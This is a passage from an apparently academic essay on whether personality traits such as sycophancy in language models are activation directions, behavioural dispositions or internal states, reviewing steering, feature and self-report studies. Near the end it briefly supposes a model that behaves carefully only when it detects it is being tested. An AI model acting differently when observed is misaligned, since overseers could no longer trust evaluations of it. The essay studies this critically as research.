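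Showing that something changes when a behaviour occurs is not enough to show that it helps produce the behaviour. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform mental tasks, but Craver argued that it is not part of the mechanism, because preventing the rise would not stop people from performing the task. Brain scanners still use blood flow as a sign of mental activity. A projection onto the trait direction could likewise be a sign of the trait without being part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

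Craver's test has two halves, one that acts on the part and one that acts on the whole. Steering seems to do the first and prompting the second. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, explain that the second half is problematic because nobody can change a whole system's activity without also changing some of its parts directly. A prompt, for instance, makes a model's behaviour sycophantic by altering its activations, not the other way round.

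Craver and his co-authors revised the test to meet this objection, so that the researcher intervenes on the input instead of on the behaviour as a whole. The revised test has four requirements, which carry over to trait directions as follows.

| Requirement | Version for a sycophancy direction |
|---|---|
| Inhibit the part while supplying the input | Prompt for sycophancy, remove the direction and see whether the reply changes |
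| Stimulate the part | Steer along the direction without the prompt and see whether the reply becomes sycophantic |
| Supply the input and observe the part | Prompt for sycophancy and see whether the projection rises along with the behaviour |
| Match the ranges | Check that steering changes the projection by amounts that also occur under prompting |

The last requirement is easy to overlook. In the two-dimensional example above, steering at Wu and Henriksson's strength would raise a reply's projection from 2.0 to 12.0, far above the average of 4.0 for replies that showed the trait. A change in behaviour at that strength may be weak evidence of how the model works without steering.

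If all four experiments succeed, the direction is probably part of the mechanism that leads from prompt to reply. They do not show that the direction and the trait are identical, just as the neuron's firing is only one part of the worm's retreat. Craver and colleagues also present the test as a way of gathering evidence, not as a theory of what the whole consists of.

An experiment that fails to change the behaviour is less informative because, as Baumgartner and Casini point out, the revised test can identify parts of a mechanism but cannot rule them out. When one kidney is removed, the body still regulates its fluids because the other kidney compensates. Likewise, if a model remains sycophantic after a direction is removed, another route through the network may have taken over.

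### Traits across matched situations

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tried to trace traits from a model's activations to its choices and then to its social skills. They adapted a framework from the psychologist David Funder, in which persons, situations and behaviours each help explain the others. In their version, the "person" is a representation inside the model.

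They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, has a fixed direction and a level of activity that is zero for most tokens. Researchers hope that single features will correspond to single concepts, whereas a difference of means may mix several.

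To find features related to the Big Five traits, the researchers started from 100 categories of everyday situations. A language model suggested which traits each category could bring out, and three experts checked the suggestions. For each trait, the model then wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same event. On a karaoke night, for example, the extraverted reaction is to energise the room with upbeat songs, while the introverted one is to watch and sing occasionally. Because both reactions in a pair begin with the same situation, a feature that responds only to karaoke should be active equally often in both.

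A feature became a candidate if it was active in at least 80 more reactions of one kind than of the other, and in at least a fifth of the reactions of one kind. The researchers then steered the model with each candidate at several strengths while it answered six open questions, one for each facet of the trait. A judge model and human experts checked for coherent replies that shifted in line with the trait. A feature qualified if steering with it produced such a reply to at least one question.

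This rule is lenient because an irrelevant feature with a 10% chance of appearing to work on any one question would have a 47% chance of passing at least one of six. Psychologists reviewed 723 candidate features and accepted 138. The study's main results concern one feature per trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more general reasons to doubt that steering picks out a unique direction.

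The researchers also tested whether the features depended on particular wording by having a model rewrite all the pairs with different vocabulary and sentence structure but the same meaning. The extraversion feature was active in 429 extraverted and 110 introverted reactions before the rewriting, and in 446 and 148 after it. The difference for neuroticism fell from 274 to 151. For openness it fell from 132 to 95, not far above the cut-off of 80. Exact phrases therefore can't explain most of the differences, although a shared tone might have survived the rewriting.

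The conscientiousness feature is harder to interpret, because 86% of its strongest activations were on full stops. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it responds to the meaning of the whole preceding clause. It must respond to something besides punctuation, since it was active in 347 conscientious reactions and only 31 careless ones, and both kinds end in full stops. But it might respond to good conduct in general rather than conscientiousness in particular. For example, one of the careless reactions is to procrastinate on a project the boss needs by the end of the day, which many readers would call bad behaviour.

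### Steered choices

The next test used TRAIT, a benchmark in which users describe a situation and ask for advice. Each answer option reflects a high or low level of a trait, and the trait score is the share of valid answers that are high-trait options. Zhang and colleagues steered with their features in both directions. For comparison, they also steered with mean-difference directions from contrastive activation addition.

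| Trait | No steering | Feature, positive | Feature, negative | Mean difference, positive | Mean difference, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.705 | 0.785 | 0.628 | 0.807 | 0.422 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.870 | 0.904 | 0.829 | 0.715 | 0.763 |
| Extraversion | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.397 | 0.295 | 0.143 |
| Neuroticism | 0.212 | 0.441 | 0.102 | 0.929 | 0.127 |
| Openness | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.516 | 0.614 | 0.352 |

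Steering with the features moved all five traits in the expected directions, and at least 94% of answers remained valid. These situations were separate from the six questions used to select the features, which partly makes up for the lenient selection rule. The effects on extraversion and neuroticism were large, but openness barely moved. For openness, negative steering changed about one choice in 200, and the difference between negative and positive steering was less than three percentage points.

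The mean-difference directions gave less consistent results. Steering towards extraversion lowered the extraversion score from 0.446 to 0.295, and steering away from it lowered the score to 0.143. The conscientiousness score also fell in both cases. The neuroticism score of 0.929 comes from the 14% of answers that were still valid, and in one published example the model repeated the same sentence more than 20 times.

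These failures matter because most trait directions in the literature are differences of means. If such a direction captures extraversion, pushing along it should not make a model's choices more introverted. The steering may have been too strong, lowering the score at both signs and hiding a smaller effect in the expected direction. The comparison was also uneven, since the researchers used the layers where they had found their features and a fixed strength taken from earlier work. Neither method worked better for every trait. For agreeableness and openness, the mean-difference directions moved choices much further than the features did, with about as many valid answers.

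The experiment supports the one-trait view for extraversion and neuroticism in one model. It gives that view little support for openness, and it does not fully meet Craver's matching requirement. The positive setting added each feature at the highest level recorded during the autoencoder's training. The negative setting subtracted the same amount, although a feature's own activity never falls below zero.

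### Effects on social and cognitive tasks

A trait should also affect performance on tasks that contain no questions about it. Zhang and colleagues applied the same features to SocialEval, which tests interpersonal abilities through scripted social scenes. Steering towards extraversion raised expressive skill from 0.447 to 0.521 but lowered goal regulation from 0.389 to 0.289. Steering towards conscientiousness raised responsibility management from 0.571 to 0.618, and steering away from it lowered the score to 0.446. The researchers consider these gains and losses consistent with research on human personality.

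The match is looser than the researchers suggest. Steering towards neuroticism raised the capacity for social warmth from 0.500 to 0.561, which they attribute to more emotionally expressive replies. Steering towards agreeableness, the trait most closely tied to warmth, raised it only to 0.506. Predictions made in advance would be more convincing, because researchers can find a human parallel for almost any pattern once they have seen it.

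Some of the numbers are also doubtful. Every score for artistic skill is a multiple of 1/13, which suggests that the test has only about 13 questions. If so, the rise from 0.615 to 0.769 under extraversion steering is a difference of two questions. For four abilities, the results for extraversion and neuroticism are identical to four decimal places under both positive and negative steering, which is more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence.

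In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) strengthened or suppressed neurons associated with each Big Five trait and measured the effects on reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. They compared the results with predictions from human psychology, such as that high openness should help with flexible thinking and high neuroticism should impair performance. The direction of the effect matched the prediction in 14 of 19 comparisons. Random guessing would match at least 14 about 3% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they are not, and openness supplied seven of the matches.

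Much of the effect was not specific to any trait. All ten conditions, high and low for each trait, raised the average score for following instructions by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points and lowered the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. High and low extraversion are opposites, so extraversion cannot explain why both moved the scores in the same direction. A general disturbance from altering the neurons is a better explanation.

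Comparing the high and low versions of a trait removes this common effect. The gap between them, regardless of which did better, averaged about 12 points for openness and extraversion and 4 for neuroticism. Some effects on untrained tasks therefore seem specific to a trait, but comparing steered models only with an unsteered one will overstate them.

### Scoring a model by interpolation

If the one-trait view is right, researchers should be able to read a model's personality from its activations. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to do this. The model answers questions under a prompt that encourages a trait, a prompt that discourages it and a neutral prompt. A judge rates the encouraged and discouraged replies, which gives two anchor scores, $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{neg}}$. The activations then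 determine where the neutral condition falls between them:

$$c = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{neu}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}}) \cdot (\bar h_{\text{pos}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}})}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{pos}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}} \rVert^2}, \qquad \hat s = s_{\text{neg}} + c\,(s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}})$$

Here each $\bar h$ is the mean activation in one condition. If $c$ is below 0 or above 1, the method sets it to the nearer limit.

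In the earlier two-dimensional example, the trait-showing replies had a mean of (4, 2) and the trait-suppressing replies a mean of (1, −2). If the neutral replies have a mean of (2, 1), then $c$ is 15/25 = 0.6. If the judge's anchors are 90 and 10, the trait score is 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58.

The resulting scores changed little when the researchers reworded the prompts. For Qwen 2.5-7B, extraversion scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 across sets of questions, compared with 15.3 for the judge's direct ratings of open-ended answers. This is evidence that the scores are reliable, but not that they measure the intended trait.

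The final score agrees with the judge partly because the judge supplies both anchors and the score must lie between them. If the neutral replies lie near the trait-showing end, $c$ is close to 1 and the score is almost entirely a judge rating. This may have happened with agreeableness, for which Qwen scored 93.4 by interpolation and 93.3 by direct rating. The published tables give only the final scores, so they don't show how much the activations contributed.

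Extraversion is more informative because the models are further from the extremes.

| Model | Extraversion, direct judge rating | Extraversion, interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 58.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.3 | 51.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.0 | 60.2 |

The two methods rank the models in opposite orders. The judge's ratings of Mistral varied widely between sets of questions, with a standard deviation of 24.9, so its place in the first column is uncertain. Even so, there is no evidence here that the activations track the differences the judge found. Neuroticism scores were also 8 to 20 points higher by interpolation than by direct rating. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's preferences can affect the absolute scores and say that their main claim is about stability. To test validity, researchers could check whether $c$ alone, without the anchors, predicts how people rank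 the neutral replies of many models.

### Projections that follow the system prompt

If behaviour and direction measure one trait, projections should also rise gradually as the trait becomes stronger. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested a version of this on Llama 3.2 3B. They had another model, Claude Haiku, write system prompts for an assistant that would express a trait at a given level, with five prompts for each level from 1 to 5. They then projected the activation at the last token of each prompt onto the trait direction.

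The projections generally rose with the requested level. The level explained 73% to 90% of their variance for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, but only a little over half for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer with the highest average on the same test.

The result shows that the activations contain graded information about the trait a prompt requests. It cannot show that the model then behaves accordingly, because the researchers took the projections before the model replied and did not rate replies in this test. The projection may only reflect how strongly the prompt is worded. Shorter prompts also produced more extreme scores, even when they meant the same thing as longer ones.

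Eighty people designed chatbots for emotional support and predicted the chatbots' traits. Their predictions differed significantly from the projections for 11 of 15 traits. For example, users expected less sycophancy than the projections indicated. Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but the projections may have been wrong. The study lacks ratings of the actual conversations, which could have shown whether the predictions or the projections were more accurate.

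### Shared labels and a test that avoids them

All these studies rely on a language model's idea of the trait at more than one step. Claude Haiku wrote both the prompts used to find Karny and colleagues' directions and the graded prompts used to test them. Ma and colleagues used one judge for both their anchors and their comparison ratings. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a single model wrote the reactions, paraphrased them and screened the steered replies. The problem is widespread. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive personality directions from questionnaire prompts, trait descriptions or the last tokens of replies.

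If two procedures rely on the same stereotype of an extravert, their results will agree even if the model has no corresponding tendency. In the equations above, the stereotype adds to the covariance of the errors. A better test would use behaviour that a fixed rule can score without any judgement about personality.

If one attribute lies behind both self-reports and behaviour, steering along its direction should change both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks from psychology. In one, the player turns over cards for rewards but risks finding a losing card, and in the other, the player earns more by pumping up a balloon but loses if it bursts. The models also answered two questionnaires. The researchers steered along the same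 direction at the same strength in every task, and counted an effect only if it clearly exceeded the effects of random directions.

Directions built from trait descriptions changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed gambling behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own choices in each gambling task clearly changed choices in the same task in all 16 combinations of method, model and task, but had weak, inconsistent effects on self-reports. They kept only 7% of their effect in the other gambling task, so they did not capture a general willingness to take risks either.

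Directions derived from direct instructions, such as an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible, affected both gambling and self-reports. But when the researchers removed the components related to surface cues, mainly quantity words, only 32% of the effect on gambling remained. They also combined a direction that changed gambling with the reverse of one that changed self-reports. In 77% of cases, the models' gambling and self-reports then moved opposite ways.

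A defender of the one-trait view can reply that risk-taking is an unusual trait, since people who take financial risks do not always take physical ones, and that two gambling tasks are a narrow sample of behaviour. Steering also changed choices on TRAIT, which shows that an internal feature can affect more than self-description. However, those choices were between pieces of written advice, and choosing between them is much closer to the written reactions used to find the features than choosing a number of cards is. The evidence for a single trait is therefore strongest where the behaviour consists of choosing or writing trait-like text.

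## The view that the trait is the behaviour

Some philosophers and psychologists hold that having a trait is tending to act in certain ways. On this view, a direction in a model's activations can cause sycophancy or help researchers control it, but it cannot be sycophancy. Similarly, the structure of a pane of glass makes the glass fragile, but fragility is the tendency to break. If steering along a direction changes how a model describes itself but not how it gambles, the direction may never have been the trait.

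### Traits as dispositions

Philosophers call a tendency of this kind a disposition. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, argued that many everyday words for people's minds and characters describe dispositions. He was attacking the picture of the mind as a hidden machine whose inner events move the body. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if hit, without reporting any event inside it. To call a man vain is to say that he tends to boast, seek attention and dwell on his successes when he has the chance.

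No single reaction makes someone vain. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett notes that Ryle declined to define vanity or wit in terms of inputs and outputs. Likewise, a sycophantic model doesn't have to praise every bad poem. The view therefore allows exceptions, but it doesn't specify how many there can be before a trait word stops applying.

The psychologists Buss and Craik (1983) measure dispositions with what they call the act frequency approach. Following the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, they treat a statement about someone's disposition as a summary of what that person has done. For *The act frequency analysis of interpersonal dispositions* (1981), they asked people to name typical acts and assembled 100 for each of three traits: aloofness, gregariousness and submissiveness. They then worked out which acts were central to each trait and which were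 peripheral. In their approach, a person's level of a trait is the relative frequency of its typical acts in that person's behaviour over a period of observation.

A disposition in Ryle's sense is slightly different from a summary of past acts. A glass that nobody has hit can still be brittle, and a newly trained model can be sycophantic before anyone has used it. This difference matters a great deal for people, because a psychologist can't put them in every situation of interest, but it matters less for a model, because a researcher can record its responses to thousands of prompts in an afternoon.

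Counting acts also requires deciding which trait each act belongs to. Angleitner and Demtröder (1988), in *Acts and dispositions*, repeated the procedure in German with six traits and 100 acts per trait, and found that many acts were highly typical of more than one trait. Praise for a mediocre poem, for example, could count as sycophantic or as warm.

### Dispositions in language models

Schwitzgebel defends a current version of the view in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. Schwitzgebel holds that extraversion is a pattern of dispositions. Extraverts' brains produce their characteristic behaviour, but on this view anything with exactly the same dispositions as an extravert would be equally extraverted, even if its internal workings were radically different. Schwitzgebel offers this as an intuitive account of personality traits and then argues that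 beliefs work the same way.

Schwitzgebel's dispositions include feelings and thoughts as well as outward acts. An extravert, for example, tends to enjoy parties as well as attend them. If language models have no experiences, they can at best be in-between cases. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests a separate concept, "belief*", which doesn't require experience. A model has a belief* if, among other things, it states the claim consistently when asked, uses it when it is relevant to something else, and doesn't abandon it without new evidence. A corresponding "sycophancy*" would be enough for most research on models. It would also be fairly demanding, because a model that flatters users under one wording of a prompt but not another would not clearly have it.

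Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call accounts that include experience "wide" dispositionalism and accounts that leave it out "narrow". They place narrow dispositionalism close to interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it does. The same standard could apply to traits. Suppose a model usually picks the answer its user favours. If the hypothesis that it picks whichever answer comes first predicts its choices just as well, an interpretationist has no reason to call the model sycophantic.

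Narrow dispositionalism and interpretationism don't require any particular internal structure, but they can still allow a trait to explain something. Schwitzgebel points out that saying a glass broke because it was fragile is a real explanation, even though it doesn't mention molecules. It rules out, for instance, that the glass was sturdy and someone hit it with a hammer.

### Recognising a character without knowing its mechanism

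People often recognise a character long before they know what produces it, and Loi (2026) builds an argument on this ability in *This Is So Claude!*. People who use Anthropic's model Claude a lot sometimes read an unfamiliar text and feel that it is "so Claude". Loi's opening example is a LinkedIn post that strings together the model's verbal habits, such as calling things "load-bearing". Readers can recognise the manner without knowing which model, conversation or process produced the text, even if a human wrote it as a parody.

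Loi starts from this recognition and leaves questions about mechanisms for later. The argument has two steps, and both are conditional:

1. Suppose that readers' judgements of how Claude-like a text is come in degrees, hold up on unfamiliar tasks, and survive the removal of the model's name and catchphrases. The best explanation may then be that the readers are tracking a real pattern of dispositions, which Loi calls a character.
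2. If the character unites several dispositions, such as what the model notices in a question and how it handles disagreement, a compact pattern in the activations may explain why they go together.

Loi compares the first step to recognising the guitarist David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar solo. The style is real even though other guitarists can copy it. Loi presents no data and accepts that some, perhaps most, "so Claude" judgements may rest on a stereotype of the brand. An experiment could test this by asking people to rate unlabelled texts with the familiar phrases removed.

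Either step can also succeed without the other. If researchers found no compact pattern in the activations, the character could still be real, with its causes spread across the network. Conversely, if steering along a direction made a model sound like Claude, but the unsteered model did not behave that way, the direction would not explain any character that the model naturally has.

This means investigating behaviour first, but Loi is not a behaviourist and thinks a character can have objective causes inside the model. Being able to recognise a trait without knowing its mechanism also doesn't prove that the trait is only behaviour. Physicians recognised malaria by its recurring fevers long before anyone discovered that it was a parasitic infection.

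### Whether behaviour has authority over labels

Dispositionalists can argue from how directions get their labels. Researchers name a direction "sycophancy" because they computed it from replies that a judge had already classified as sycophantic. If projections onto the direction turned out to be high for replies that flatter nobody, researchers would probably conclude that they had mislabelled it, not that they had discovered hidden sycophancy in blunt replies.

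Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give reasons to take this view seriously. They discuss probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as the truth of a sentence, from a model's activations. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may instead detect what experts widely believe, because the two coincide in most of the training examples. In one case, a probe trained only on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. A sycophancy direction could similarly respond to agreement of any kind. To find out, a researcher would need to test it on cases where agreement is not sycophantic, such as when the user is right.

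Friedman and Duede also describe a case from neuroscience. Researchers had applied electrical signals to the whole body of weakly electric fish to study how the fish respond. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. They learned which internal mechanism to look for by observing the fish's behaviour.

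But a label first applied because of behaviour can later be applied on other evidence. Malaria was once identified by its fevers, but doctors now diagnose it with a blood test, and someone can carry the parasite without having a fever. The argument from labels works only if "sycophantic" is more like "fragile", which describes how easily something breaks, than like "malaria", which names an infection that can cause fever.

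Schwitzgebel has a practical argument that could support this view. If we had one word for beliefs in people with ordinary brains and another for people with the same dispositions but brains that worked differently, we would soon want a third word for what both groups have in common. That third word would be the most useful, because we mostly care about what people will do, think and feel. This seems right for a user who asks for feedback on a business plan, since undeserved praise misleads them in the same way whatever produced it. An engineer may instead want to know whether training that stops flattery about business plans will also stop it about medical decisions, and the answer may depend on whether one mechanism produces both.

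### The same trait in different models

The other main argument comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who pointed out in the 1960s that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can presumably all feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. If so, pain can't be identical to any one kind of brain state. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Applied to traits, the argument is that sycophancy can't be any particular internal state, because many models are sycophantic and their internals differ. Loi similarly argues that another model or a human imitator could share Claude's character.

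Two models can have different activation coordinates without differing internally in a way that matters. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the trait direction was (3, 4) and a reply at (2, 1) had a projection of 2.0. Suppose a second model's activations are arranged identically except for a quarter turn. Its trait direction is (−4, 3), the same reply lies at (−1, 2), and the projection is again 2.0. Every distance and angle is the same, so it would be misleading to say that the second model realises the trait differently.

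A better case would involve two models that use different processes. One might give up a correct answer because the user's objection makes it less confident. The other might remain just as confident but favour whatever reply the user would like. Both would get the same score on a test that counts abandoned answers, but no rotation would turn one process into the other. Comparing models with people gives a stronger argument. We call courtiers sycophantic although they have no activation vectors, so sycophancy in general can't be a direction in a neural network.

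The trait and the direction could still be identical within a single model. The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam along these lines. A lottery's winning number changes each week, but in any given week it is one particular number. Likewise, sycophancy could be one direction in OLMo 3 and a different one in Llama 3. Schwitzgebel acknowledges an unresolved dispute between philosophers who identify a trait with the role that a state plays in producing behaviour and those who identify it with whatever state plays that role in a given system.

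One weakness of the reply is that it requires each model to have one state that plays the whole role, and the evidence for this is poor in at least one case. The directions that Kocielnik, Song and colleagues derived from choices in one gambling task lost nearly all their effect in the other, so there was no single direction in these models to identify with risk-taking.

The reply also makes comparisons between models harder to understand. If sycophancy is one state in OLMo 3 and another in Llama 3, saying that OLMo 3 is more sycophantic can't mean that it has more of the same state, so the comparison has to be based on behaviour. A defender of the reply can accept this and say that behaviour defines the role while the direction fills it. They would then disagree with the dispositionalist mostly about whether the word "sycophancy" names the role or the direction.

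### Self-descriptions that don't match behaviour

The more serious problem for the view is that different measures of behaviour disagree. If a trait is a pattern in a model's behaviour, that pattern has to exist. Four studies compare models' self-reports with their other behaviour.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-trained models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation. They repeated each item 27 times, varying the system prompt and level of randomness. The models also did tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game for risk-taking, a test of social stereotypes, and questions that checked whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. To test sycophancy, the researchers had the models answer a moral dilemma, then showed it to them again with a user's opposing opinion.

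Only about 24% of the relations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models tended to do better. GPT-4o matched the expected direction in 68% of cases and Qwen3 235B in 82%, though only Qwen3's result was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues then instructed the models to be agreeable, which strongly affected self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. Instructions to show self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but not the risk-taking. However, agreeableness and sycophancy are different traits, and so are self-regulation and caution with cards. The results may therefore show that relations between human traits don't carry over to models, rather than that two measures of one trait disagree.

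Contreras avoids this difficulty by comparing self-reports with ratings of the same traits. Of the 300 items, 240 were direct statements, and factor analysis of the models' answers to these gave five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each of the 25 models replied five times to each of 20 ordinary prompts, for 2,500 replies in total. Judge models rated every reply on the five traits, and people rated a sample of 300 of them. The correlations across models were as follows.

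| Trait | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |

Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlations in the first column. Contreras estimates that this noise would have capped them at .55 to .78, depending on the trait. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, but the models that called themselves guarded were not the ones people found guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, although self-reported verbosity had almost no relation to how many words a model wrote (.12). With only 25 models, each correlation is uncertain, but the 95% confidence interval for the average of .09 has an upper bound of .18.

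The result for responsiveness shows that relying on judge models alone can mislead. A researcher who checked the self-reports only against judge models would have found a correlation of .53 and might have declared the questionnaire valid. The self-reports were also inconsistent across formats. When Contreras asked about the same habits through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the two rankings of the models were unrelated (−.07).

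Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, found a smaller gap. Experts wrote 20 situations that a police officer might face, each with six reasonable responses, one for each trait in the HEXACO personality model. HEXACO resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility. A language model expanded the set, and the researchers collected about 4 million responses from models playing fictional police officers. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 4B, a small model.

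Trait scores from these choices correlated with scores from a HEXACO questionnaire at 0.25 to 0.35. Yost and colleagues consider this evidence of convergent validity, though correlations of this size mean the two measures share only about 6% to 12% of their variation. The choices also predicted results on other tests better than the questionnaire did. For example, agreeableness correlated with EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence, at 0.70 when measured by choices and 0.51 by questionnaire.

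The format may account for part of the disagreement. An officer who picks the agreeable response can't also pick the conscientious one, whereas a model answering a questionnaire can claim every desirable trait. The situation explained 38.9% of the variation in choices, compared with 3.8% for average differences between personas. Because the model was playing assigned characters, the study provides little evidence about what traits it has when it answers as itself.

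Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, come closest to Buss and Craik's method, which they cite. They studied AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, for example by searching files and running code. They collected 345,667 records of agents at work from public benchmarks and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models. A language model labelled what the agent did at each step, such as planning or checking a result, and a dictionary-based program counted types of words.

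This produced 318 features. The researchers adjusted for the task and for the software through which the model acted. After this adjustment, 179 features were stable for the same model on the same task, 118 of those also showed similar differences between models on different tasks, and 79 of those also distinguished the models well enough to be kept. Factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six traits. Two describe actions (planful and deliberate), and four describe wording (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist).

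The dispositionalist view requires behavioural tendencies that persist across tasks, and these results show that models have some. But these tendencies were almost unrelated to the models' self-reported Big Five traits. The average absolute correlation was 0.11, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Planfulness correlated with self-reported conscientiousness at 0.12, and being energetic correlated with extraversion at 0.07. In people, such correlations are around 0.30.

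Some of these comparisons are weaker than the trait names suggest. The study counts an agent as "responsible" if it uses words like "we", "please" and "thanks", and as "energetic" if it writes things like "let me check". These habits unsurprisingly fail to match a questionnaire about agreeableness or extraversion. Planfulness is a fairer comparison because it measures how often the agent states what it will do next. It also correlated with task success (0.38), so it reflects more than a habit of wording.

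### Giving priority to conduct

A behaviourist can reply that these studies mostly discredit questionnaires. Answering a questionnaire is behaviour, but not a typical example of the trait. If Buss and Craik asked people to name sycophantic acts, people would probably mention praising bad essays, not ticking "agree" next to "I tend to flatter people". Models' self-descriptions are unreliable, likely because, as Contreras suggests, training teaches models to present themselves as helpful assistants without making their other behaviour match.

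People have the same problem. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses someone who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but often acts as if they were not. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that this person has the belief or that they lack it. A model that calls itself open but refuses harmless requests could be a similar in-between case. This view is more lenient than the behaviourist's reply because it gives the self-description some weight.

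The reply is harder to apply to traits that are largely a way of talking. A chatbot's warmth is mostly in its wording, and a sentence such as "I really want to help you with this" both describes the model and is an example of warmth. Ignoring all of a model's statements about itself would leave out some of the relevant behaviour.

The remaining measures still disagree when questionnaires are left out. In Contreras's data, human and judge ratings of the same models' deference correlated at only .25. Yang and colleagues' three measures of sycophancy also disagreed, although none was a self-report. Someone therefore has to decide which behaviour counts as the trait. Schwitzgebel accepts a similar consequence for belief*, and says that an attribution only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. A company that runs a mathematics tutor may then call a model free of sycophancy because it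 sticks to correct answers, while a counselling service calls the same model sycophantic because it validates everything its users say. Both can be right, but then the question "how sycophantic is this model?" has no single answer.

Putting conduct first would also change which directions deserve their labels. The directions that Kocielnik, Song and colleagues built from trait descriptions changed the models' questionnaire answers but not their gambling. A behaviourist would have to say that these directions control how the models talk about risk and are wrongly called risk-taking directions. Other trait directions would need similar testing on tasks, because researchers have usually checked them by having judges rate written replies.

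Finally, a disposition includes what a model would do in situations that nobody has tested. Friedman and Duede note that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. A model that is careful only during tests would have an excellent record but would not be careful in Ryle's sense. Activations might distinguish it from a careful model, for instance if a persona is a set of dispositions that an internal state switches on and off. The behaviourist can accept activations as evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. But in such a case, the best evidence about the trait would come from the internal state, which the behaviourist considers only a cause of the trait.

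## The view that the trait is the internal state

If a model's internal state is the best evidence of what the model will do outside a test, the trait might be that state. On this view, sycophancy is the internal state that produces flattery, and the flattery is only evidence of it. That evidence can mislead, because a model can praise a poem for reasons other than sycophancy, and a sycophantic model can give a blunt reply.

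### Allport's realism about traits

The psychologist Gordon Allport defended a view like this about people. In the 1920s, some of his colleagues thought that traits existed in name only. Allport's *Concepts of Trait and Personality* (1927) reviewed their evidence, including a study of whether some children are generally quick and others generally slow. The children took simple speed tests, and only tests with very similar content correlated highly. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues found a similar result when they gave gambling tasks to language models.

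Allport pointed to other studies in which habits did form clusters. He concluded that each act depends partly on the immediate situation and partly on something more general in the person, which directs the response. He thought psychologists should identify a trait by what it causes, whatever its origins.

Allport's later definition, in *Personality*, by Allport and Murray, locates traits more explicitly, describing a trait as a "neuropsychic structure" that makes many stimuli "functionally equivalent" and guides similar responses to them. Dewey, in *Traits and Types*, recounts Allport's example of an American in the 1950s whose dominant trait was fear of communism. This person felt the same hatred for professors, peace organisers and liberals, though they had little in common. For a sycophantic model, a poem, a business plan and an objection to a proof might be equivalent in this way.

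Allport also distinguished common traits, which are rough dimensions for comparing people, from personal dispositions, which are the real units within one individual. A direction in one model's activations is closer to a personal disposition. This fits Lewis's reply to the argument from multiple realisation, since "sycophancy" would then be only a rough label shared across models. Allport had to infer these structures from behaviour, but language model researchers can look for them directly.

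### Lightning and electrical discharge

Philosophers in the 1950s explained how an everyday description and a scientific one could refer to the same thing. Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) argued that conscious experience might be a process in the brain. One objection is that "pain" doesn't mean "brain process", and people can describe their pains without knowing anything about brains. Place replied that "is" has more than one use. "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but someone has to look at the table to find out that "his table is an old packing case" is true, because the two phrases have unconnected meanings. That lightning is a motion of electric charges also had to be discovered.

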